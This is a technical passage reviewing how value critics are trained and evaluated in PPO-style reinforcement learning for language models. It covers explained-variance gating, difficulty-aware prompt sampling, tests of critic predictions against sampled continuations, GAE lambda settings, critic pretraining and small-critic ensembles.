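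*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports a threshold of 0.60 for explained variance. It trains models that use a search tool and gives credit to segments of a response according to the difference between two critic predictions. On held-out responses, explained variance passed 0.60 after about 100 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 150 steps for a 3-billion-parameter one. At both sizes, the method overtook ordinary PPO in accuracy at that point. The final scores were 0.79 and 0.76. A critic could pass 0.60 by predicting only prompt difficulty, but it would give every segment zero credit, because difficulty contributes equally to both predictions and cancels in their difference. Two model sizes on one kind of task are also too few to make 0.60 a general rule.

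### Choosing prompts with the critic's first value

A critic that knows prompt difficulty can help to decide what the policy should practise. Prompts that the policy always solves or always fails teach it little, and under a group baseline they produce no update at all. *S3AC* introduces Difficulty-Aware Prompt Sampling (DAPS), which selects prompts before the policy writes any responses. Since rewards are −1 or +1, it first converts the critic's value into a success rate $p_c$, and then combines it with the prompt's history:

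$$p_c = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\hat V(s_0)+1}{2},\, 0,\, 1\Big), \qquad \hat p = \frac{S + n_c\, p_c}{N + n_c}.$$

Here $N$ counts earlier attempts at the prompt, $S$ counts the successful ones, and $n_c = 3$ gives the critic's estimate the weight of three attempts. Both counts shrink by 1% per batch, so that old results from a weaker policy lose influence. DAPS then accepts the prompt with probability

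$$a = a_{\min} + (1 - a_{\min})\, 4 \hat p (1 - \hat p),$$

which peaks at a success rate of 50%. The floor $a_{\min}$, usually 0.3, keeps some very easy and very hard prompts in training.

For example, a new prompt with $\hat V(s_0) = 0.6$ has an estimated success rate of 0.8 and an acceptance probability of about 0.75. If the policy solves it once in five attempts, the estimated success rate falls to 0.425 and the acceptance probability rises to 0.98.

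The table compares DAPS with uniform sampling in otherwise matched runs. Each score is the best checkpoint's average over several benchmarks.

| Model and rollout setting | Uniform sampling | DAPS |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, groups of 8 | 79.04 | 80.49 |
| 35B, single rollout | 74.40 | 76.94 |
| 1.5B, groups of 16 | 30.87 | 31.08 |
| 1.5B, single rollout | 30.16 | 30.36 |

The gains on the 35B model are moderate, and those on the 1.5B model are small enough to be noise. With groups, DAPS also reduced the number of responses the filter discarded. The comparison with uniform sampling does not show how much the critic added, because uniform sampling uses neither the critic nor the success counts. The critic contributes most clearly on prompts the policy has never attempted, which have no success counts.

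### Predicting success before any token is written

That contribution requires the critic to evaluate unfamiliar prompts, and ordinary critics may do this poorly. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, trained a standard value head to predict from the prompt alone whether the current policy would succeed, and kept updating it as the policy changed. It ranked prompts well when they could recur during training but fell almost to chance on new prompts, so much of its apparent skill was memory of earlier results. Training can give a critic many results to memorise. In the PPO runs of Kazemnejad and colleagues, for example, the policy answered each training question 64 times.

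The paper's alternative, V0, is a value model for the state before any token is written. It does not need retraining when the policy changes, because its input includes a record of 256 prompts the policy recently attempted, each with its result. A frozen embedding model turns the prompts into vectors, and a small trained adapter compresses them into a few features. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then compares the new prompt with the record and outputs a probability of success.

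V0 learned from about 247 checkpoints of each of three policies in GRPO training, with success rates measured over ten responses per prompt. A model trained this way can predict the policy's overall success rate from its record and ignore the new prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a ranking loss that compares two prompts under the same policy, so that anything that depends only on the policy cancels.

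The table gives the AUC for separating prompts that the policy usually solves from those it usually fails.

| Policy | Value head, recurring prompts | V0, recurring prompts | Value head, unseen prompts | V0, unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.898 | 0.904 | 0.512 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.527 | 0.693 |

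V0 is clearly better on unseen prompts, although 0.7 is still far from reliable. Zhang and colleagues used its predictions to divide a fixed number of responses among prompts in GRPO training. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and $B$ responses, they estimate the strength of the learning signal as $B(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^{B-1}\big]$ and give each extra response to the prompt where it raises this estimate most. With eight responses, the estimate is highest at a success rate of about 26%, so it favours harder prompts than DAPS does. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose by about 2% compared with allocation without V0. A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), uses the prediction as a prior for the baseline when each prompt has only a few responses. Its policy gradients were smaller and steadier than GRPO's.

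V0 gives one number per prompt, so it can account only for prompt difficulty. It does that part of a critic's job without a second large model that has to be updated as the policy changes.

### Switching the critic on and off

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance to decide at each training step whether to use the critic at all. Their argument writes the return as $R = V(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is chance, and the prediction as $\hat V(s) = V(s) + e(s)$, where $e$ is the critic's error. If the error is independent of the chance, then

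$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) - \mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

Explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. In that case, the critic's advantages have lower variance than those from a constant baseline. Otherwise, the constant baseline gives variance at least as low. EVPO therefore subtracts the critic's prediction when explained variance is above zero and the mean return when it is not. The critic keeps training in both cases, so EVPO needs as much memory as PPO.

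Their experiments support the idea that a bad critic harms learning. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about 150 steps while the policy made little progress. Using the mean return for the first 50 steps, or training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand, made learning faster and steadier. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, they added random noise to a converged critic. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased and collapsed when the noise's standard deviation reached 10, about twenty times the typical value.

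EVPO then beat both fixed choices on four tasks. The figures are the best validation success rates, in percent.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

The Sokoban gain is large, and EVPO also beat StarPO-S, another PPO variant, which scored 45.5%. The mathematics result is weaker evidence, since each figure is a run's peak score on only 32 problems with 16 answers each. Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on two tasks, and all did worse than a threshold of zero.

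The choice of which responses enter the formula can reverse the gate's decision. Pan and colleagues define the score over responses to one prompt, which removes the effect of prompt difficulty and makes the comparison with GRPO fair. In their analysis of the Sokoban run, however, they compute it over a whole batch of 128 responses. With random noise of variance 0.04 added to its predictions, the critic from the illustration scores 0.65 over the whole batch, so the gate would use it. Within each prompt the same critic scores −0.84, and the group mean is clearly the better baseline.

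Scoring each prompt separately has weaknesses. If all responses to a prompt have the same outcome, the returns have no variance and the score is undefined. The score does not penalize a critic that is 0.3 too high on every response to one prompt, although this error adds noise to the policy gradient. With few responses per prompt, even the sign of the score is noisy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the true variances and that they have no bounds for finite samples.

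EVPO also uses a batch's own returns to choose the baseline for that batch, which breaks the condition for an unbiased policy gradient. The bias may be small, but Venkatraman and colleagues avoid it in TETHER, which blends the critic with the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. TETHER fits the blending weight using only earlier batches, choosing the mixture that best predicts their returns.

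A weighted average of the critic and the constant can also do better than switching between them. When the explained variance is zero, the two are equally good, and an even mixture has half the error variance of either if their errors are unrelated. Pan and colleagues rejected a continuous weight because its formula contains the unknown true values. Fitting the weight to observed returns avoids this problem, because the randomness in the returns adds the same expected error to every mixture.

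TETHER beat the plain critic on all four tasks Venkatraman and colleagues tried. On Sudoku the fitted weight moved furthest towards the critic, yet this was the task where training with the critic alone did worst. The researchers suspect that the critic's poor early predictions slowed the policy's learning from the start. Critics that received extra information during training, such as the answer or the other responses in the group, had higher explained variance than ordinary critics in all their settings, with the widest gap on Sudoku.

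## Critic predictions tested against sampled continuations

A critic can earn a high explained variance from prompt difficulty alone, so a test of credit assignment needs the true value of each partial response. Researchers can estimate that value because a language model can resume from any prefix. They give the policy the same partial response many times, let it write a fresh ending each time, and average the rewards:

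$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of continuations and $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th one. With rewards of 0 and 1, this Monte Carlo value estimate is the share of endings that reach the right answer. It has no systematic error, so researchers treat it as the ground truth and compare the critic's prediction with it.

The estimate from $K$ continuations is still noisy. If the policy's true chance of success is $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per state, which keeps the standard error at or below 0.031. Other studies use as few as 16. The error grows when researchers subtract one estimate from another to measure how much a step changed the value.

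| Continuations per state | Largest standard error of a value | Largest standard error of a change in value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.236 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

Noise in one value estimate also distorts the measured changes just before and after it, in opposite directions. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a solution in which the policy rewrites $\frac{4+3c}{7} + 2$ as one fraction. One routine step appears to lower the chance of success by 0.3 and the next appears to raise it by 0.4, although neither step is wrong or insightful. Their VinePPO algorithm, which replaces the critic with sampled estimates, uses nine continuations per estimate by default. With so few, an estimate between the two steps that was too low by chance could produce much of this pattern.

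The continuations should also follow the same rules as the responses the critic trains on. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) allow each continuation up to 8,192 new tokens, but limit a training response to 8,192 tokens in total. A continuation that starts late in a response can therefore finish after the point where training would have cut it off, which can make the sampled value slightly too high.

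### How far the predictions are from the truth

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic of DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They split the solutions into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and estimated the value at each step. The critic made systematic errors, often giving high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded and low values to states from which it almost always did.

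The VinePPO paper counted a critic's prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the sampled value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over training. Sampling noise explains little of the shortfall, because a perfect critic would pass this test almost nine times in ten even where the true value is 0.5 and the noise is greatest. VinePPO's estimates passed it 70% to 90% of the time.

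Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation too, since the researchers searched over $\lambda$, batch size, sampling temperature and other PPO settings. They reported an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 for their PPO critics, measured against ground-truth values instead of single outcomes. This measure removes the chance variation in outcomes but keeps the variation from differences in prompt difficulty, so it is consistent with these errors.

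*Bringing Value Models Back* tests whether larger critics do better, using one-shot critics, which output a value in a single forward pass. The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, stays frozen so that the critics have a fixed target. The critics range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the learning rate and training length tuned for each size and 10 random seeds per size. The test set has 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 mathematics problems, with 16 continuations sampled from each partial solution.

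Critics of every size had similar errors, which varied sharply between seeds. Noise in the reference values raises every critic's expected squared error by the same amount, so it can't obscure a large benefit from size. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports a mean squared error of 0.067 for the one-shot critic on problems like those in training. Estimating the reference values from sixteen continuations accounts for at most 0.016 of that, so the critic's typical error is between 0.23 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

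The paper attributes the flat results to a limit on what a network can compute in one pass. Each critic trained on about 100,000 to 200,000 outcomes, so a data shortage could also contribute. A data shortage is probably not the whole explanation, because critics that write out their reasoning trained on no more outcomes and still improved with size.

The one-shot critic's squared error was 0.131 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.052 on the much harder AIME 2024. According to *TPPO*, Qwen3-8B-Base solves about 8% of the AIME problems before training, so most values are close to zero, and a critic that always predicted zero would have a squared error of about 0.08 at most. The lower error on AIME therefore does not show that the critic is better at evaluating AIME solutions.

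### Errors that grow along the response

Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured average error at different points in a solution. The critic's error grew as the reasoning progressed, while the error of the sampled estimates shrank because the policy became more deterministic in later steps. They suggest that the critic relies on memorisation, and that early steps resemble its training data while later steps are more varied and require it to generalise.

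Some other results fit this hypothesis. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more diverse, sped up learning for VinePPO but not for PPO, which diverged at a temperature of 1.0. The value head that Zhang and colleagues tested ranked recurring prompts well but new ones almost at chance.

Error can also grow without memorisation. Before the first token, all responses to a prompt have the same value, and by the end each is either right or wrong. A critic that predicted only prompt difficulty would be accurate at the start and become less accurate as the responses diverged. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, its average error would rise from 0 to 0.5. Distinguishing the two explanations requires checking whether the critic's predictions change within a response, and in the right direction.

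### Following value along a response

*TPPO* measures the direction of these movements for Qwen3-8B-Base during PPO training on mathematics. At each of five checkpoints, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training prompts. The researchers sampled 128 continuations at nine positions in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length. They checked whether the critic's prediction and the sampled value moved in the same direction between neighbouring positions, leaving out intervals with no measured change.

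The critic correctly predicted whether the sampled value would rise or fall 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In one response, the policy correctly reached $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution, although every multiple of π is a solution. The sampled value fell by 0.992, or 127 of 128 continuations, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. In another response, a correct counting step raised the sampled value by 0.430, but the critic's prediction fell.

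These errors affect how training distributes credit. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward cancels when we subtract the advantages of any two positions $i < j$ in the same response, so $\hat A_i - \hat A_j = \hat V(s_j) - \hat V(s_i)$. If the true value falls between the two positions, the earlier token should get a lower advantage than the later one, but a critic that predicts a rise gives it a higher one.

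If the response about $\sin^2 x$ ended in a wrong answer, as nearly every continuation did after the false claim, accurate values would give an advantage of about −1 just before the claim and about 0 after it. Training would then penalise the claim and barely penalise the text that followed from it. If the critic instead predicted 0.500 before the claim and 0.536 after it, the advantages would be −0.500 and −0.536, so training would penalise the later text slightly more than the mistake.

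At $\lambda = 1$, such errors only add noise, but at lower $\lambda$ they also bias the average update. Since $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$, the difference for adjacent tokens before the last becomes

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) - (1-\lambda)\hat A_{t+1}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of each such token is the change in value that the critic predicts, so a critic that gets the sign of that change wrong trains the policy in the wrong direction.

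A critic whose predictions drifted downwards along every response would score the share of sampled changes that were negative, which could easily be a few points from 50%. The fall to 45.91% therefore does not necessarily mean that the critic learned the opposite of the truth. The changing policy does not explain the poor results either, because a standard critic in *TPPO* scored 50.51% with a fixed policy (95% confidence interval 49.15% to 51.79%). Replacing the squared-error loss with a classification loss gave 50.70%.

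Li, Yan and colleagues found that critics' predictions often barely change within a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics and estimated values at 19 intermediate positions in each of 64 responses. They sampled 128 to 256 continuations per position, using more where the estimate remained uncertain. The sampled values often changed sharply between neighbouring positions, but the critic's predicted changes stayed close to zero.

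They split the critic's squared error into two parts. Write $v_t$ for the true value and $\hat v_t$ for the prediction at position $t$, with bars for averages over the $m$ positions in a response:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_t (\hat v_t - v_t)^2 = (\bar{\hat v} - \bar v)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_t \big[(\hat v_t - \bar{\hat v}) - (v_t - \bar v)\big]^2.$$

The term $(\bar{\hat v} - \bar v)^2$ measures the error in the critic's average prediction over the response, and the sum after it measures the error in how its predictions change within the response. If the true values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout, its average is correct, and its mean squared error of 0.16 comes entirely from missing the drop.

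During training, the critics' average predictions for each response became better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones, while a smaller share of the variation in their predictions came from within responses. This also supports the simpler explanation of why errors grow along a solution, since a nearly flat prediction cannot follow values that move towards 0 or 1.

### Choosing between next steps

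A critic could misjudge the size of every value and still rank alternatives correctly. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the step with the highest value estimated from sampled continuations. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random choice for most of training and improved only slightly.

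*Bringing Value Models Back* reports better results from a similar test. For each of 1,024 problems, the policy wrote several candidate segments, and 32 continuations from each candidate determined which was best. The table shows how often the one-shot critic chose the best one.

| Candidates | One-shot critic | Random choice | Critic's accuracy divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.500 | 1.2 |
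| 4 | 0.388 | 0.250 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.204 | 0.125 | 1.6 |

The critic's accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, but so does chance accuracy. Relative to chance, the critic does somewhat better with four or eight candidates than with two, although the paper describes its accuracy as falling quickly towards chance. The standard error of each accuracy is at most about 0.016, so the critic clearly has some skill.

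Sampling noise in the reference labels also makes the critic look worse than it is. If two candidates have true values of 0.55 and 0.50, and each is sampled with 32 continuations, the better candidate gets the higher sampled value only about two thirds of the time, so even a perfect critic would often disagree with the label. A critic that scores 0.604 against such labels may be noticeably better at identifying the truly better candidate than that score suggests, but it would still often rank the wrong candidate higher.

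### Why some results are above chance

The two ranking tests use different candidates. Kazemnejad and colleagues compare short steps and try to split any longer than 100 characters. The segments in *Bringing Value Models Back* average about 120 tokens, so each has more room to make progress or introduce a mistake, and larger differences in value are easier to detect.

The critics were also trained differently. In the VinePPO study, the PPO critic started from the supervised model and learned while the policy was changing. *Bringing Value Models Back* first pretrains its critic on a frozen policy and uses the same kind of target throughout. No study changed only the candidates or only the pretraining, so the contribution of each is unclear. A critic does not seem to learn the direction of value changes from pretraining alone, given the score of 50.51% under a fixed policy.

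That score also comes from a different task. Ranking compares alternative texts that start from the same point, whereas the sign test compares a prefix with a longer version of itself. If predictions drift with length, the drift affects the sign test but largely cancels out when ranking candidates of similar length.

Both tests are also hard because, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, most steps barely change the chance of success. For individual tokens there is a simple reason. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) uses continuations to compare a token with the alternatives the policy might have written in its place. If the policy writes the token with probability $\pi$, the success rate is $Q$ after the token and $Q_{\text{alt}}$ after an alternative, so

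$$V = \pi Q + (1-\pi) Q_{\text{alt}}, \qquad A = Q - V = (1-\pi)(Q - Q_{\text{alt}}).$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the advantage of a token with probability 0.99 is between -0.01 and 0.01. Language models write many tokens with probabilities this high, so most positions have little advantage for a critic to detect.

In the PPO runs tested in *TPPO*, between a third and a half of the intervals had no measured change. Some of the remaining changes were only noise, so the researchers repeated the test on changes larger than one standard error. About a third of random changes would pass this filter, but 60% to 68% of the measured ones did, which means many of them were real. The standard critic trained with a fixed policy still scored only 51.19% on the filtered intervals, so noise in the sampled values doesn't explain why it was so close to chance.

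Critics can still learn which responses are likely to succeed, as the critic in *Unlocking the Critic* did for attempts at the same problem. Credit assignment depends on finding the step where a response went wrong, but a critic can predict success without finding that step, by gradually recognising signs of trouble such as a long and confused argument.

### Untested tasks and sizes

All four studies of one-shot critics concentrate on mathematics problems with a checkable answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* also reports a squared error of 0.058 for its critic on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The policies have between 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest critic has 14 billion. *S3AC* compared a 35-billion-parameter model's critic with fresh samples, but the samples started from the prompt, so the comparison tested the critic's estimate of difficulty and not its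 ability to track progress through a response.

*TPPO* also trains policies on coding tasks, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, but it uses mathematics to test the critic against sampled continuations. It tests positions a tenth of a response apart, so it can miss a value that drops and recovers between them. Venkatraman and colleagues trained critics on Sudoku, code reasoning and formal proofs with 4-billion-parameter models. They evaluated the critics by explained variance and the policy's rewards, without sampled continuations, and call for experiments on long agent tasks.

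Agent tasks are harder to test because the text is only part of the state. To continue from the middle of a terminal session, researchers must also restore the files and running programs from that point. Longer responses also require more sampling. Testing nine positions with 128 continuations each in a 100,000-token response would take about 58 million new tokens, if the average continuation covers half the response.

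The four studies also leave out RLHF, where a reward model gives graded scores. The same method would work there, but the standard error would depend on how much the scores vary, so the limit of 0.031 for 256 continuations would not apply.

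## Why critics learn poorly on long responses, and training changes that help

The critics in the previous section often predicted nearly the same value throughout a response, even where the true value changed sharply. Since early 2025, researchers have proposed several reasons why critics do worse as responses get longer. Most of their fixes change only how the critic starts, what it trains on or how strongly the policy relies on it.

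### The reward fades with distance

Many PPO implementations use $\lambda = 0.95$. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces this setting to robot simulations and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode. In language model training, the only reward usually arrives at the end. GAE gives that reward a weight of about 0.006 for a token 100 tokens earlier, and $0.95^{8192} \approx 3 \times 10^{-183}$, effectively zero, for a token 8,192 tokens earlier.

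If the critic's targets use the same $\lambda$, each one uses value estimates only about $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ tokens ahead on average. Unless the critic generalised across positions, information about the reward would then need roughly 400 updates to get from the end of an 8,192-token response to its start, and the policy would keep changing during those updates.

Yuan and colleagues therefore use two values of $\lambda$. The critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, so every token's label is the actual return, while the policy's advantages use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and varied the policy's $\lambda$. Accuracy on AIME problems was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.

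They argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias under this scheme, but the GAE error formula in the first section shows that it can when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1. In this experiment, the reduction in noise seems to have helped more than the bias hurt.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, let the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$. They set the look-ahead $1/(1-\lambda)$ to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response, which gives

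$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With their $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for a 400-token response and 0.998 for an 8,192-token one. The first token still gets almost none of the outcome directly, because the outcome's weight there is about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$ at any length. Only tokens in about the last quarter of a response get more than 1%. *S3AC* uses the same formula with $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the first token about half of the outcome.

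| Rule for the policy's λ | λ at 8,192 tokens | Weight of the outcome at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸³ |
| Fixed at 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| *VAPO*, α = 0.05 | 0.9976 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | 0.999888 | 0.40 |
| *S3AC*, α = 1.5 | 0.99992 | 0.51 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatraman and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.999888$ so that the outcome would keep 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. They compared it with $\lambda = 1$ on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning puzzles, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The lower value gave clearly higher rewards, both with an ordinary critic and with one that could see the correct answer. The runs differed only in $\lambda$, which isolates its effect, but each setting had just two random seeds. They point out that earlier studies, including the one behind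 DeepSeek-R1, compared 1 with much lower values such as 0.95, skipping the range just below 1.

The best $\lambda$ probably depends on the critic and the task. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that $\lambda = 1$ worked best for the policy in its experiments, where mathematics responses had at most 3,072 tokens.

The good results at 0.95 and 0.99 are harder to explain. Early tokens at these settings depend on the critic for their credit, and critics in other studies got the direction of value changes right only about half the time. The 32-billion-parameter critics may have been better, or reducing noise may matter more than assigning credit accurately. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor *VAPO* compared the critics' predictions with sampled continuations, a check that would help settle the question.

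### A critic that starts from a reward model

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, plain PPO made the model worse from the start. Responses became much shorter, and AIME accuracy ended at 5.6%. A rule-based verifier scored the answers and did not favor short ones, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantage estimates.

The critic had started as a copy of a reward model. Because reward models tend to score unfinished text low, the critic's predictions rise along the response. Each rise looks like progress, and earlier tokens have more rises ahead of them, so they get larger advantages. In the summary example from the section on building critics, the first token would have an advantage of 5.52 at $\lambda = 1$, while tokens near the end would have advantages close to zero.

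Rescaling the advantages to mean zero leaves this tilt in place. Late tokens get negative advantages, which discourages the model from continuing to reason. Yuan and colleagues measured a strong correlation between a token's position and its advantage, and they consider it the cause of the collapse in response length.

They fix this with value pretraining, in which they freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the critic on the actual returns before the policy starts to learn. The value loss falls quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and then slowly as the critic learns which tokens help. After pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

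More pretraining was not always better. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest run overfitted, which is plausible because all the pretraining data came from one frozen policy.

Together, pretraining and the separate $\lambda$ settings raised AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The contribution of each is less clear. The run meant to omit only the separate $\lambda$ settings has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, so it probably shows the effect of the policy's $\lambda$, not the effect of setting the critic's $\lambda$ too low.

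### A new value head dominates the gradient

*S3AC* found that in the first 10 updates of pretraining its 35-billion-parameter critic, the newly initialised value head accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm, although it has only 2,048 parameters. Its gradient was therefore at least about ten times as long as the gradient of all the other trained parameters combined.

The formulas explain why. Write $h$ for the hidden state at one token, $w$ for the head's weights, and $e = w^\top h - R$ for the error. With the loss $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, the gradients are

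$$\nabla_w \ell = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h \ell = e\,w.$$

The gradient for the head's weights $w$ is proportional to the hidden state $h$, while the gradient that enters the rest of the network is proportional to $w$. If the 2,048 entries of $h$ have a typical size of 1, the norm of $h$ is about 45. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the norm of $w$ is about 0.45, a hundred times smaller.

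This imbalance matters because gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold, often 1. In *S3AC*'s test, the gradient's length averaged about 14 over the first 20 updates, so clipping at 1 divided every part of it by about 14, including the small part in the pretrained layers.

*S3AC* draws the head's initial weights with a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, where $H = 2{,}048$ is the hidden state size, and raises the critic's clipping threshold from 1 to 10. The small weights keep the first predictions close to zero, which limits the error $e$ and therefore the size of the whole gradient. They do not balance the gradients, since they make $\nabla_h \ell$ even smaller.

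| Test | Setting | Value loss, first 20 steps | Value loss, last 20 steps | Updates clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |
| Initial weights | 1/(H+1) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| Initial weights | 0.1/(H+1) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.8% |
| Initial weights | 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |
| Clipping threshold | 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 99.7% |
| Clipping threshold | 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 12.5% |
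| Clipping threshold | none | 0.39 | 0.20 | n/a |

The two tests used different pretraining data, so their losses can't be compared. Rewards are −1 or 1, so a critic that always predicted 0 would have a loss of 0.5. With initial weights of 0.01, the critic started with a higher loss than that. Smaller initial weights fixed this, but most of the difference was gone by the end of pretraining.

Raising the clipping threshold changed how many updates were clipped but had no visible effect on the loss. One likely reason is that Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, so shrinking every gradient by a similar factor changes little. The imbalance exists, but these tests give little evidence that clipping at 1 harms the critic. They also cover only pretraining, so they do not show how either change affects the policy.

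### Too few long correct responses

A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses may get very few examples of long responses that succeed. For the 35-billion-parameter model in *S3AC*, 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct. After 1,600 training steps, the share was 61.8%.

Given these numbers, a critic could easily learn to use length as a shortcut. A critic that learned only that responses of this length almost always fail would predict about −0.90 for them, but the correct average for the later policy is about 0.24. The critic would be wrong by more than half the reward scale on the responses that training had improved.

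*S3AC* therefore pretrains the critic on responses from policies of different strengths, taken from several stages of earlier experiments. The stronger policies supply the long correct responses that the initial policy rarely writes. However, a critic trained on this mixture in principle learns something like an average of the policies' values, which later updates on the current policy's responses have to correct.

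Early in reinforcement learning, the mixed-data critic had higher explained variance and lower loss than a critic pretrained only on the initial policy, but the gap narrowed as the other critic adapted. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with the mixed-data critic had an average benchmark score of 80.78, against 79.86 for the other. The mixed dataset had 327,680 responses against 65,536, and almost ten times as many tokens, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The runs were not repeated, so the final gap of 0.92 points could also be chance.

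Venkatraman and colleagues suggest the same kind of pretraining for future work, reasoning that a critic trained on varied policies should adapt better when the policy shifts. They pretrained their own critics for only 20 steps.

### Keeping up with the policy

If the critic learns faster than the policy changes, its predictions can stay close to the current policy's values. Yuan and colleagues and *VAPO* use a critic learning rate twice the policy's. *S3AC* uses five times the policy's rate and trains the critic on each batch twice and the policy once. Older theory on actor-critic methods supports the idea, but none of the three papers reports a test of faster critic updates on their own.

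Updating the critic faster takes more compute, which a smaller critic could offset. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could usefully guide a policy with 8 billion, although less well than a critic as large as the policy. They then tried to close the gap by averaging the predictions of two small critics.

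Averaging helps only if the critics make different mistakes. If each critic's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

Averaging two critics halves the variance of their errors if those errors are independent, but does not reduce it if they are identical. Two copies of the same pretrained model, trained on the same responses, made nearly identical predictions, and averaging them barely improved the policy. Liu and colleagues then trained each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt, which made their predictions differ and clearly improved the policy.

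The method, called AsyPPO, also uses disagreement between the critics. It drops the advantages of the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, on the theory that the policy learns little from them. It also excludes the 20% of tokens on which they disagree most from the entropy bonus, a reward term that encourages varied output. In separate tests that reused each batch four times, the first change added about 6 points to the average test score, and the second beat an ordinary entropy bonus by about 7. Agreement is an imperfect signal, though, because two critics from the same checkpoint can make the same mistake.

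With a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed but two worked, and two 4-billion-parameter critics did best. Adding a third or fourth critic helped little, while larger critics kept improving the policy. The method used about 20% less peak memory than ordinary PPO, and each step was about 20 seconds shorter. Liu and colleagues judge the critics mostly by how well the policy learns, so the results show that small critics can be useful, but not whether averaging makes values more accurate within a response.

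### Noisy rewards

The labels are sometimes wrong. A reward model can score a worse answer higher, and when no reference answers exist, developers may use the majority vote of several sampled answers, which can also be wrong. Random errors that average out make the critic's task harder without changing the best prediction. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, change what the critic learns to predict.

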